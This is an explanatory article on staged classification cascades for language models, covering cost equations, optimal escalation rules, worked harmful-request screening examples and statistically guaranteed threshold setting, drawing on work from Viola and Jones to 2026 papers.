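# Staged classification in language model pipelines: cost, accuracy and when to escalate

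## How staged classification works and how its cost is counted

Staged classification sorts many items without examining every one in detail. Each item first goes through a fast test that takes little computation. Only the items it can't classify go on to a slower test that takes more. Computer vision researchers used the method in the 1990s to find faces in photographs, and developers of large language models now use it to answer questions at lower cost and to screen requests for harmful content.

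A staged classification system, or cascade, is a sequence of classifiers or models, called stages, ordered from cheap to expensive. An item moves to the next stage only if the earlier ones do not settle it. Escalating an item means passing it to the next, more expensive stage (many papers write "defer"), and the escalation rate is the share of items passed on. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a cascade as a collection of models and a rule for choosing which of them handles a given item.

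The simplest rule compares an escalation signal with a threshold. The signal is a score, such as the probability that the cheap model assigns to its own preferred answer. If the score is above the threshold, the cascade returns the answer and stops. Otherwise, it runs the next model and applies the same test. If it reaches the last model, it returns that model's answer whatever the score. Researchers often evaluate a signal by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

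Two related methods also use more computation on some items than on others. Routing, unlike staged classification, chooses one model for an item before any model has answered. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) organise their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, around this distinction. Early exit stops a single model's computation before its last layer or before it has read the whole input.

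Many cascades detect something, such as faces or harmful requests, and they can err by missing a target or by flagging a non-target. Recall is the share of targets that a detector catches, so a detector with 90% recall misses one in ten. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. How much each error matters depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are targets. When the base rate is very low, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

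### The face detector of 2001

Today's cascades are usually traced to the face detector in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001), which was built to run on the ordinary computers of the time. It slides a small window over a photograph, at many positions and sizes, and decides whether each window contains a face. The test set of 130 photographs contained 507 faces and produced about 75 million windows, so nearly all the work in such a task is rejecting windows that don't contain a face.

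So the detector rejects windows with as little computation as possible. Its tests compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. A classifier with only two of these tests, which rely on the eyes usually being darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose, takes about 60 processor instructions. With its threshold set low, it kept every face in a validation set and rejected 60% of the other windows. The full detector has 38 stages with 6,061 brightness tests in total, but the average window in the test photographs needed only ten tests, because the first or second stage rejected most windows.

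A window counts as a face only if it passes every stage, and therefore the rates multiply along the chain. In the journal version of the work, Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, write the recall D and the false positive rate F of a cascade with K stages as

D = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K  and  F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K,

where dᵢ is the share of faces that stage i keeps and fᵢ the share of non-faces. Take ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces. The chain keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces, and 0.30¹⁰, or about 0.0006%, of the non-faces. A classifier that lets through 30% of non-faces is a poor one, and ten of them in a row make an excellent filter. The demanding part is the 99%. Viola and Jones reached such figures by lowering each stage's threshold until it kept enough faces in a calibration sample, meaning labelled items set aside for choosing thresholds,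 and they accepted the extra false positives for later stages to remove.

The rates dᵢ and fᵢ are defined only over the windows that reach stage i, which have already got past every earlier stage. Later stages therefore classify harder windows than earlier ones, and a designer cannot predict how a classifier will perform as the tenth stage from its rates on a random sample of windows.

Before Viola and Jones, a face detector by Henry Rowley and colleagues had used a fast, rough neural network to find candidate regions for a slower, more accurate one. Viola and Jones used 38 stages instead of two. In a companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, they wrote that the design suits tasks in which positives and negatives are very unequal in number.

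Viola and Jones report that their detector ran about 15 times faster than Rowley's and about 600 times faster than another accurate detector of the period. Both speedups come partly from the cascade and partly from a new, very quick way of computing the brightness tests. A smaller experiment in the 2004 paper isolates the effect of staging. It compared a cascade of ten stages of 20 tests each with a single classifier that used 200 tests of the same type. The cascade was nearly 10 times faster, with little difference in accuracy.

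### The cost equation

Let the cheap stage cost c₁ per item and the expensive stage c₂, and let e be the escalation rate. Every item pays for the first stage and a share e also pays for the second:

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂.

Running only the expensive stage would cost c₂ per item. As a fraction of that amount, the cascade saves

saving = 1 − (c₁ + e × c₂) / c₂ = 1 − e − c₁/c₂.

The last term is the inverse of the cost ratio, which is the cost of running the expensive stage on one item divided by the cost of running the cheap stage on it. Even if nothing escalates, the saving cannot exceed 1 − c₁/c₂, which is 98% at a cost ratio of 50 and 50% at a cost ratio of 2. If e rises above 1 − c₁/c₂, the cascade costs more than running the expensive stage on every item. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives the same break-even point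 in terms of the share of items the cheap stage settles, which must be more than c₁/c₂. That threshold is 2% at a cost ratio of 50, which almost any first stage can manage, and 50% at a cost ratio of 2.

In these formulas, c₁ is easy to understate because it has to include the cost of everything needed to produce the escalation signal. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, studied a signal that requires asking the small model the same question several times and measuring how far its answers differ in meaning. With k repetitions, c₁ is the cost of k small-model calls, and the cascade is cheaper than always using the large model only if the cost ratio for a single call exceeds k/(1 − e). For ten repetitions, the ratio must exceed 11.1 when 10% of questions escalate and 14.3 when 30% do. One of their model pairs differs in size about twelvefold,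 which leaves almost no room for a saving at any escalation rate. They warn that the more usual accounting, which treats the whole first pass as one unit, hides the problem. That method also adds the small model's pass to the cost of the always-large baseline, so the cascade can never appear more expensive than the baseline.

*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) runs a group of small models first and escalates an item to the large model when they disagree. If the small models cost almost nothing, the fraction saved equals the share of items that do not escalate. If k small models run one after another and each costs as much as the large model, the total can reach k + 1 times the cost of using the large model alone. In that paper, running several small models added negligible cost once the large model cost about 50 times as much as a small one.

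The term e × c₂ can understate the cost of escalation, because the items that escalate may be longer than average and so cost more. Elbakoury and colleagues consider a router that sends 2% of requests to a model 25 times more expensive per token (the unit of text by which providers charge). If all requests are equally long, the router cuts the cost by a factor of 16.9 compared with sending every request to the expensive model. If those 2% are a hundred times as long as the others, it cuts the cost by a factor of only 1.46. Hard questions are often long, so an estimate of savings based only on the share of calls is likely to be too high.

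A third stage adds its cost multiplied by the share of items that the first two leave unsettled, and later stages are added the same way. The break-even test, however, does not always hold with more than two stages. In another example from Elbakoury and colleagues, three stages cost 1, 2 and 100 units, and the first settles only 10% of items, far below the 50% it would need to break even against the second. Removing it still raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22 units, because the second stage cannot settle those items with confidence and they go on to the 100-unit stage.

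### A million items

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first stage costs 1 unit per request, catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones. The second stage costs 50 units per request, catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. Requests that the first stage does not flag go through as harmless. Flagged requests escalate to the second stage, whose classification is final.

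The first stage flags 950 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones, for a total of 50,900 and an escalation rate of 5.09%. The total cost is 1,000,000 × 1 + 50,900 × 50 = 3,545,000 units, about 93% less than the 50,000,000 units needed to run the expensive stage on everything. The formula gives the same saving, 1 − 0.0509 − 0.02 ≈ 0.93. The second stage catches 90% of the 950 harmful requests that reach it, or 855, and flags 1% of the 49,950 harmless ones, or about 500.

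| | Cheap stage alone | Expensive stage alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in units | 1,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 3,545,000 |
| Harmful requests caught, of 1,000 | 950 | 900 | 855 |
| Recall | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 9,990 | about 500 |

The cascade catches fewer harmful requests than either stage would alone, because the system flags a request only if it fails both tests, but it also eliminates nearly all the false alarms. The share of flags that are correct rises from about one in twelve with the expensive stage alone to nearly two in three with the cascade. Compared with the expensive stage, the cascade saves the operator about 46 million units and misses 45 more harmful requests, a saving of roughly a million units per additional miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss causes, which the cost equation leaves out.

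Harmful requests make up less than 2% of what escalates. When harmful requests are rare, the escalation rate nearly equals the first stage's false positive rate, as Viola and Jones noticed in face detection. To lower the cascade's cost, an operator has to reduce the number of harmless items that the first stage flags.

### If the stages make the same mistakes

The example assumes that the stages err independently, so the second stage catches 90% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones regardless of how the first stage classified them. There is no reason to expect this of real classifiers, and the direction of the resulting error differs for the two rates.

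The cheap stage misses 50 harmful requests, and the expensive stage alone would miss 100. If the 50 are all among the 100, the cascade misses 100 and recall stays at 90%. If the two groups don't overlap, the cascade misses 150 and recall is 85%. Assuming the stages' mistakes are independent gives a recall of 85.5%, close to the pessimistic end. For harmless requests, the same assumption gives a result much nearer the optimistic end. The expensive stage alone would flag 9,990 of them. If the cheap stage also flagged all of these among its 49,950, the cascade would remove none of the expensive stage's false alarms. Shared mistakes therefore protect recall but weaken the reduction in false alarms, so the estimate of 500 false alarms is more doubtful than the estimate of 85.5% recall.

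Evidence suggests that language models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. This agreement was stronger among more accurate models. The result is only indirect evidence about cascades because it does not measure how often both models are wrong, but it does make independent errors a poor default assumption.

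Shared difficulty can also hurt a cascade whose stages answer questions. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a case where half the questions are easy and half are hard. The small model gets every easy question right, and a perfect check escalates only the hard ones. The large model would also get every easy question right but only 20% of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 60%. Using that 60% as its accuracy on escalated questions predicts that the cascade will be right 80% of the time. The cascade is actually right 60% of the time, because the large model receives only hard questions.

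### Why the first stage caps recall

In the million-item example, the first stage wrongly clears 50 harmful requests. The second stage never receives them, so improving it cannot recover them. Even a perfect second stage would raise recall only from 85.5% to 95%. Whenever a cascade clears the items it does not escalate, its recall cannot exceed that of its first stage.

When Viola and Jones tried to plot their detector's full range of settings, they could lower the last stage's threshold to find more faces only until that stage let everything through, as if they had removed it. To find more after that, they had to loosen the stage before it.

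Lowering the first stage's threshold catches more harmful requests but raises the cost. Suppose the first stage now catches 99% of harmful requests but flags 20% of harmless ones. Recall for the whole cascade rises to 89.1%, almost as high as that of the expensive stage alone. However, the first stage now escalates 200,790 requests, the total cost roughly triples to 11 million units, and false alarms increase to about 2,000. The saving is 78%, down from 93% at the higher threshold, where the cascade missed more harmful requests.

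Some designs let the first stage flag items as well as clear them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind design whose first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal states a language model has already computed. The probe clears requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a second language model. The cascade still misses any harmful request that scores below the lower threshold. But requests above the upper threshold stay flagged without going through the expensive second stage, so the cascade can catch harmful requests that the second stage would miss. It also keeps any false alarms the probe raises above that threshold.

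### What a saving is measured against

Several kinds of evidence on cascades exist, and they support different claims. Theory derives the best escalation rule, or a guaranteed limit on errors, from stated assumptions. Benchmark tests measure accuracy and cost on questions with known answers. They are often replay tests, which apply escalation rules to answers recorded in advance. Without live traffic, replay tests cannot show how requests queue for a busy model. Detection tests use labelled harmful and harmless items to estimate recall and false positive rates. Latency tests measure delay on serving hardware. Observing deployed systems comes closest to answering an operator's question. This includes shadow deployment, in which a company runs a system on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them.

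Any of these can yield a percentage saved, but the percentage means little without its baseline. The most common baseline is the expensive model applied to everything. It makes the saving look largest, and it is fair only if the operator would otherwise have paid for that. Another baseline is the system previously in use. In the example, the cascade costs 93% less than applying the expensive model to everything. But an operator who had been running only the cheap stage would see the bill rise by a factor of 3.5 and recall fall from 95% to 85.5%, in exchange for eliminating 99% of the false alarms.

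The hardest test for a cascade is a comparison with the best single model at the same budget. The cascade in the example costs about 3.5 units per request, and a single classifier at that cost might do as well and be simpler to run. Bouchard (2026) made this comparison on five benchmarks in *Is Escalation Worth It?* and found that two-model cascades were more accurate by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Pishehvar and colleagues add a control that escalates the same number of items at random. If a cascade can't beat this control, its escalation signal adds nothing, and any gain comes from using the large model more often.

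Studies also differ in what they count as cost. A comparison of methods in *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) lists API prices, the share of calls that go to the stronger model, parameter counts, recorded run time and latency measured on the serving hardware. These measures are not interchangeable. A cascade that halves the API bill may still make its hardest requests slower, since each has to wait for two models in turn.

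## Theory: when an item should be escalated

The cost equation includes the share of items escalated, but not which items they should be. Two cascades with the same models and the same cost can differ greatly in accuracy, depending on which items they escalate. Jitkrittum and colleagues derived the optimal escalation rule for a pair of fixed models. No operator can follow it exactly, because it depends on probabilities that nobody knows, but it shows what an escalation signal should measure and when the cheap model's confidence is a poor substitute for it.

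### The optimal rule

Suppose an operator can escalate at most a fixed share of items, say 20%, and wants as few wrong answers as possible. The expensive model gives the final answer for escalated items, and the cheap model gives it for the rest. For an item x, let p₁(x) be the probability that the cheap model answers correctly and p₂(x) the probability that the expensive model does.

The cap makes the problem awkward, because escalating one item leaves less room for the others. Jitkrittum and colleagues replace it with a price c on every escalation and minimise

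error rate + c × escalation rate.

Raising the penalty c on each escalation reduces the number of escalations worth making, so under mild conditions every cap on escalations has a penalty that leads to the same policy. The penalty is measured in accuracy, unlike the computing costs c₁ and c₂ in the cost equation. At c = 0.05, an escalation is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points.

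With a price instead of a cap, the operator can decide each item separately. Keeping item x at the cheap stage adds its chance of a wrong answer, 1 − p₁(x), to the expected total. Escalating it adds 1 − p₂(x) + c. Escalating is therefore better if

1 − p₂(x) + c < 1 − p₁(x), which rearranges to p₂(x) − p₁(x) > c.

An item should be escalated when the expensive model's chance of being right exceeds the cheap model's by more than the price of escalation. An operator who would rather set a cap on escalations can rank the items by their gain, p₂(x) − p₁(x), and escalate from the top until the cap is reached or no item with a positive gain remains.

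The argument applies to each item separately, so it also covers items that differ in cost. If a document costs ten times as much to escalate, the accuracy gain required to escalate it can be ten times as high. A wrong decision loses only the difference between the actual gain and the required gain, which is small for borderline items. The same reasoning extends to strategies that mix cascading with routing, and to longer cascades, where Bouchard shows that at the best settings every threshold yields the same accuracy gain per unit of cost.

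A much older result turns out to be a special case. In 1970 C. K. Chow studied a classifier that may decline to answer, at a fixed price per refusal. Declining is equivalent to escalating to a second model that is always right. Setting p₂(x) = 1 turns the rule into

escalate if p₁(x) < 1 − c,

which is Chow's rule. It depends on the cheap model alone. At c = 0.05 the threshold is 95%. Real expensive models make mistakes, and the threshold should fall accordingly: if the expensive model is right 80% of the time on every item, it drops to 75%.

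### When confidence is enough

The optimal rule requires p₂(x) before the expensive model has run, and running the model to find it would incur the cost the rule is meant to avoid. Most cascades leave p₂ out and escalate whenever the cheap model's confidence is below a threshold. This is optimal if the expensive model is equally reliable on every item, since the gain from escalating is then largest where p₁ is smallest.

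Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. A threshold on p₁ gives the best accuracy at every escalation rate if p₁ and p₁ − p₂ rank the items in the same order. A threshold on either quantity escalates the items it ranks lowest, so if the rankings agree, both thresholds escalate the same items. If the rankings disagree about more than ties, at some escalation rate the threshold on p₁ escalates an item with a small gain instead of one with a larger gain.

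The expensive model's accuracy can vary between items, and confidence will still rank them correctly as long as that accuracy rises more slowly than the cheap model's all the way from the hardest items to the easiest. Suppose the cheap model's chance of being correct, p₁, rises from 30% on the hardest items to 95% on the easiest, while the expensive model's, p₂, rises from 70% to 98%. The gain from escalating then shrinks from 40 points to 3. Many pairs of a small and a large general-purpose model probably follow this pattern, which would explain why such a crude signal works well. Confidence doesn't have to be accurate as a probability either. If a model overstates its chance of being correct by ten points on every item, the ranking stays the same and the operator only has to move the threshold.

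Here is a case where the rankings disagree, with a price of 0.05:

| Item | Chance cheap model is right | Chance expensive model is right | Gain | Gain minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problem | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Obscure trivia question | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Spelling question | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The optimal rule escalates only the algebra problem and the spelling question, which no confidence threshold can do. The cheap model's confidence is lowest on the trivia question, so any threshold high enough to escalate the algebra problem also escalates the trivia question, at a cost of 0.05 for a gain of 0.02. Escalating the spelling question requires a threshold above 0.90, which escalates every item.

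The disagreement lowers accuracy far more when the cap is tight. If the operator can escalate only one of the three, it will choose the trivia question if it goes by confidence, and average accuracy will rise from 61.7% to 62.3%. Escalating the algebra problem instead would raise it to 75%.

### Three failures of confidence

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the rankings come apart, and they built image-classification experiments to produce each one.

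Escalating items based on the cheap model's confidence can work poorly when the expensive model is a specialist. The rule escalates every item on which the cheap model has low confidence, including items on which the expensive model may be worse. In one experiment, the cheap model was trained on all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The expensive model was trained on every dog picture, covering 119 categories, plus a varying share of the other pictures. When that share was 100%, the confidence rule worked about as well as a rule that also used the expensive model's confidence. When it was 4% or 2%, the confidence rule did clearly worse, because it kept escalating pictures that weren't of dogs.

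Noisy labels waste escalations in a different way. If the recorded answer to an item is essentially random, both models are right only by chance, and escalating gains nothing. The cheap model's chance of being right is also very low, so a confidence rule escalates these items first. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, another image collection, and much of the confidence rule's allowance went to images that neither model could classify. They found the same weakness in a collection with naturally occurring label errors and a noise rate of 60%. Trivia questions with no settled answer would cause similar waste in a language model cascade.

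The last cause of failure is a shift between the training data and the data in use. After a shift, a model's confidence may no longer track its chance of being right, and one model may be affected more than the other. In this experiment, some categories had 500 training images and the rest only 50, while the test images were spread evenly over all categories. The larger model did better on the rare categories, so a good rule would have escalated those images, but the smaller model's confidence did not identify them reliably.

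These failures have a common form, which Bouchard expresses as an identity. Let A₁ be the AUROC with which a signal separates the cheap model's right answers from its wrong ones, and A₂ the AUROC with which the same signal separates the expensive model's right answers from its wrong ones. Let v₁ and v₂ be each model's share of right answers multiplied by its share of wrong ones. Averaged over all escalation rates, the accuracy gained over escalating the same number of items at random is

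v₁ × (A₁ − ½) − v₂ × (A₂ − ½).

Suppose a cheap model is right 60% of the time, an expensive model is right 80% of the time, and a signal has an A₁ of 0.8. If the signal is unrelated to the expensive model's mistakes, A₂ is 0.5 and the average gain is 0.24 × 0.3, or 7.2 percentage points. If the signal mostly reflects how hard a question is for any model, A₂ might also be 0.8, which would reduce the gain by 0.16 × 0.3, or 4.8 points, to 2.4 points. The gain is three times as large in the first case, even though the signal predicts the cheap model's errors equally well in both, which is how signals are usually judged.

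### Learning the gain directly

If confidence ranks items by the wrong quantity, an obvious remedy is to estimate the right one, the gain from escalating. Jitkrittum and colleagues run both models on a labelled sample and train a very small neural network to predict this gain using only the cheap model's outputs. The network's target can be the observed result (+1 if only the expensive model is right, −1 if only the cheap model is, and 0 otherwise) or the difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct label. Alternatively, the network predicts the expensive model's confidence, and the rule subtracts the cheap model's confidence from it. The cascade runs the network after the cheap model, at almost no extra cost, and escalates when the predicted gain exceeds the price of escalating.

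These learned rules did better than confidence in all three failure settings, but added little when the models were ordinary and well matched and the labels were clean. The choice of training target also matters. The dog specialist was often highly confident about pictures that weren't of dogs, so a rule trained to predict that confidence would send it more of them. The specialist's probability for the correct label is a better target because it is low on those pictures.

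The approach can work only if the cheap model's outputs carry information about the expensive model's mistakes. If they carry none, the best prediction of p₂ is a constant, and the learned rule reduces to a confidence threshold. The rule can also overfit. When the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the non-dog images, which made its errors harder to predict, the learned rule fitted its training sample closely but did not generalise to new images, even though its network had only two small hidden layers. An operator therefore needs to test a learned rule against plain confidence on new labelled data before relying on it.

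### When misses and false alarms cost different amounts

The rule so far counts every error equally. A detector's errors are of two kinds, and an item it doesn't escalate can go either of two ways: the system clears it or flags it. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, given its score at the cheap stage. Let a miss cost M and a false alarm F, and let the expensive stage have recall r, false positive rate f and price c per item, all in the same units. The expected costs are

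- clear now: q × M
- flag now: (1 − q) × F
- escalate: c + q × (1 − r) × M + (1 − q) × f × F.

The best action is the one with the lowest expected cost. Comparing escalation with each alternative gives two thresholds. Escalating beats clearing when q is above

(f × F + c) / (r × M + f × F),

and it beats flagging when q is below

((1 − f) × F − c) / ((1 − f) × F + (1 − r) × M).

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give these formulas in medical terms and credit the two thresholds to Pauker and Kassirer, who derived them in 1980. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* illustrates the idea with a feverish child in rural Burkina Faso. Without a test, the clinician treats the child if the probability of malaria is above a single threshold. A test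 costs something, so it is worth doing only if its result might change the decision, and this replaces the single threshold with two. The clinician does nothing below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests only between them, where the test is worth its cost.

Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 10, and the expensive stage has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, as in the million-item example. With no second stage, the system should flag any request whose chance of being harmful exceeds 1/11, or 9.1%. If escalation costs 0.05, the system should clear requests below 0.7%, flag those above 47% and escalate the rest. If escalation costs 0.5, it should escalate only those between 5.7% and 25%. If escalation costs more than about 0.81, the expensive stage is not worth using on any request.

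The formulas assume that r and f are the same at every score. If the same requests are hard for both the cheap stage and the expensive one, escalation is worth less in the middle of the band than the formulas imply.

Choosing M and F is a matter of judgement, and published weights are easy to misread. In tuning a detector of requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues weight the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate on attacks. These weights apply to rates, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so the weighting does not imply that they consider a single false alarm worse than a single miss. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, it would amount to treating each miss as about 100 times as bad as each false alarm.

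### One threshold or a band

The 2001 face detector uses a single threshold per stage, and the cost comparison shows when that is right. In the million-item example, a request that the cheap stage flags has a 1.9% chance of being harmful. With the costs just given, that is inside the band from 0.7% to 47%, so every flagged request should be escalated. An upper threshold would have no effect unless the cheap stage could give some requests a probability of harm above 47%.

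A single threshold is therefore the right design when the cheap stage can rule items out but never provides enough certainty to flag one. It is also nearly right when the expensive stage almost never misses a target and costs little to run, or when a false alarm is much worse than a miss, because each of these conditions moves the upper threshold towards 100%.

A band is better if the cheap stage can recognise some targets with near certainty and the expensive stage would miss a fair number of them. In the numerical example, cutting the expensive stage's recall from 90% to 50% lowers the upper threshold from 47% to 16%.

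A cascade can also reverse the face detector's rule by flagging every item that scores above a threshold and escalating the rest. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) applies this design to machine-written text. The first stage looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer has built into a model's output. If the watermark score is high enough, the cascade flags the text at once. Otherwise it runs a more compute-intensive detector, which uses a language model to process the text. This makes sense when a strong watermark is good evidence that a text is machine-written but a weak one proves little. The cascades improved detection, though a simple statistical model that combined both scores did better still. That model needs both scores for every text, so it doesn't save compute as a cascade does.

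If the expensive test runs only after a negative result, a target is missed only when both tests return a negative. In the million-item example, this would raise recall from 85.5% to 99.5% by Böttcher and Felder's formulas, which assume that the tests err independently. But because targets are rare, about 95% of requests would escalate, the saving would fall from 93% to 3%, and false alarms would rise from 500 to about 59,000.

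Kramár and colleagues describe a simple way to set the band, which places its edges at equal distances on either side of the score at which the probe would switch from clearing to flagging. They prefer to choose the edges separately, because the costs don't require the band to be symmetric. Their procedure starts by sending every request to the expensive model, then returns requests to the probe, working up from the lowest scores or down from the highest. At each step it chooses the side that adds less error per expensive call saved. Sometimes returning requests to the probe reduces error, because the probe is right about requests that the expensive model gets wrong. Escalating as many requests as possible is therefore not always the most accurate policy.

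### Additions from 2026

The optimal rule needs p₁ and p₂, but a real cascade usually has only a confidence score. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under two assumptions, a plain threshold on that score does at least as well as any more elaborate use of it, such as escalating two separate ranges. The assumptions are that the error rate never rises as confidence rises, and that the expensive model's errors are independent of the cheap model's confidence.

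The independence assumption is strong. It means that the expensive model is equally reliable at every level of the cheap model's confidence, which is close to the case in which Jitkrittum and colleagues had already shown that escalating by confidence is optimal. The theorem excludes more complicated rules only under the assumption that items difficult for the cheap model are not also more difficult for the expensive one.

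For classification, Charalampakos and colleagues relax this slightly by letting the expensive model's reliability vary with the class that the cheap model predicts. The best policy then sets a separate confidence threshold for each predicted class. At those thresholds, the cheap model's error rate must exceed the expensive model's by the same amount in every class, except for classes that the cascade should always keep or always escalate. Suppose the excess were 30 points at one class's threshold and 10 points at another's. For each extra item escalated near the first threshold, the operator could escalate three fewer near the second, which would lower the bill without changing the total error. With only two classes, harmless and harmful, the thresholds are the edges of the band of scores that the cascade escalates. Separate thresholds could also help with the dog specialist, because the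 cascade could escalate readily when the cheap model predicts a dog and rarely otherwise.

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), the system decides whether to escalate while the cheap model is still writing its answer. As it writes, the cheap model estimates how likely the answer is to be right. At each step the system either continues or stops and escalates, weighing the cost of more computation against the penalty for an error. This is an optimal stopping problem. The system can abandon an attempt that is likely to fail and send the item to the expensive model without waiting for the cheap one to finish.

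### Why the saving is an empirical question

No theorem of this kind gives the size of the saving, which depends on how the gains are distributed over real items. Charalampakos and colleagues work out a case in which the answer has a formula. They assume that confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the cheap model's chance of error is 1 minus its confidence, and that the expensive model never errs. If the operator tolerates an overall error rate b, the best threshold is

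1 − √(2b),

and the escalation rate is the same number. Tolerating 10% errors means escalating 55% of items, and tolerating 5% means escalating 68%. Any other distribution would give other figures.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a learned rule's loss relative to the optimal rule, counting both errors and the cost of escalations, is at most twice the root-mean-square error in the estimated gain from escalating. If that error is five percentage points, the bound allows a loss of ten points, which could wipe out the benefit of the cascade. The bound is mainly useful as a reason to expect that better estimates will help.

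Measured savings vary widely, as expected. Charalampakos and colleagues built cascades from language models of about one billion and four billion parameters and measured how much computation they saved compared with running the larger model on every item. With no loss of accuracy, the cascade saved 82% on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, 68% on recognising emotions in tweets and 16% on sorting news by topic. On detecting fake news, it saved 46% but lost two points of accuracy. The largest saving, 97% on English-to-German translation, arose because the larger model translated much worse than the smaller one, so the best policy was to escalate almost nothing. An operator could have saved as much by dropping the larger model.

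These percentages also depend on an unusually large cost ratio. In the paper's accounting, the smaller model costs between 1% and 4% as much to run as the larger one, although it has about a quarter as many parameters. By the cost equation, the reported savings imply escalation rates of about 16% for film reviews and 82% for news topics. If the larger model cost four times as much to run as the smaller one, in line with their sizes, the cascade with the same escalation rates would cost 59% less than the larger model alone on film reviews and 7% more on news topics.

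## Theory: setting thresholds with a guaranteed error limit

The formulas for the best threshold need probabilities that operators can only estimate. Operators usually label a calibration sample, try many thresholds on it and keep the cheapest one that reaches the desired accuracy. That threshold may do worse on items outside the sample. Statistical methods can limit how often this happens, but they can't prevent it entirely.

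### Why a tuned threshold misses its target

Suppose an operator wants 90% accuracy and picks the cheapest threshold that scores at least 90% on the sample. That threshold usually only just passes, so its accuracy on new items is about as likely to be below 90% as above it. Trying many thresholds makes this worse, because some pass by luck and the cheapest one that passes is more likely to be one of these.

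*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured how often such thresholds fail. It used language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer, and tuned a confidence threshold for GPT-4 on 500 items that people had labelled. It repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test items. On summaries, the tuned threshold reached its target of 90% agreement with people in only 47.5% of the splits. On chatbot answers, the threshold reached its 85% target in 54.4% of the splits.

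The remedy is to require a margin on the sample, large enough that

P(accuracy ≥ T) ≥ 1 − δ,

where T is the target and δ is the permitted chance of missing it. The probability is over the random draw of the sample. With δ at 10%, an operator who used the method on many tasks would expect to miss the target on at most one task in ten.

One standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, requires accuracy on the sample to exceed T by √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n counts only the sampled items above the threshold, the ones the cheap model would answer. For n = 500 and δ = 10%, the margin is 4.8 points, so certifying 90% accuracy requires 94.8% on the sample. For n = 100, the margin is 10.7 points, so even a perfect score can't certify 90%. Jung and colleagues use an exact binomial calculation, which requires a smaller margin. It certifies 90% with 460 right answers out of 500, or 95 out of 100. The smallest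 sample that can pass is 22 items with no mistakes, because a model that is right 90% of the time has a 9.8% chance of getting 22 in a row right, just below δ.

These margins cover a single threshold. An operator who tests 500 thresholds has 500 chances to accept a bad one by luck, and the crude correction, dividing δ by 500, raises the Hoeffding margin for 500 items from 4.8 to 9.2 points. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids this increase. The operator starts at the strictest threshold, works down until one fails the test, and keeps the last one that passed. The chosen threshold can miss the target only if the first threshold that truly misses it passes the test, and the chance of that is at most δ. With this procedure, Jung and colleagues met their targets in 90.8% and 91.0% of the divisions, close to the 90% they had set.

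### BARGAIN

Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, apply the same idea to sorting large document collections, for example finding which of a set of contracts relate to a particular law. Their method is called BARGAIN. A simplified version appears in hamel.dev's *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade*, a note on a talk by Shankar. With the margin added, it has four steps:

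1. Run the cheap model on every record and keep the probability it gives to its own label.
2. Label a random sample of about 500 records with the large model.
3. Treat each confidence value in the sample as a possible threshold, and measure how often the two models agree above it.
4. Keep the cheapest threshold that meets the target with the required confidence, and escalate every record below it.

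Without the margin in step 4, the recipe fails about half the time, as GPT-4's tuned threshold did.

The original algorithm chooses its sample as it runs. It takes 20 candidate thresholds, spaced evenly through the ranked records, and starts with the highest. It draws records at random from those above the threshold, labels them with the large model and repeats a statistical test after each label. The test allows for this repeated checking, so sampling can stop as soon as the threshold passes. The test also accounts for how much the results vary, so it needs fewer labels when the cheap model is nearly always right. The algorithm then moves to the next threshold down, reusing its labels. When more sampling no longer looks worthwhile, it returns the last threshold that passed.

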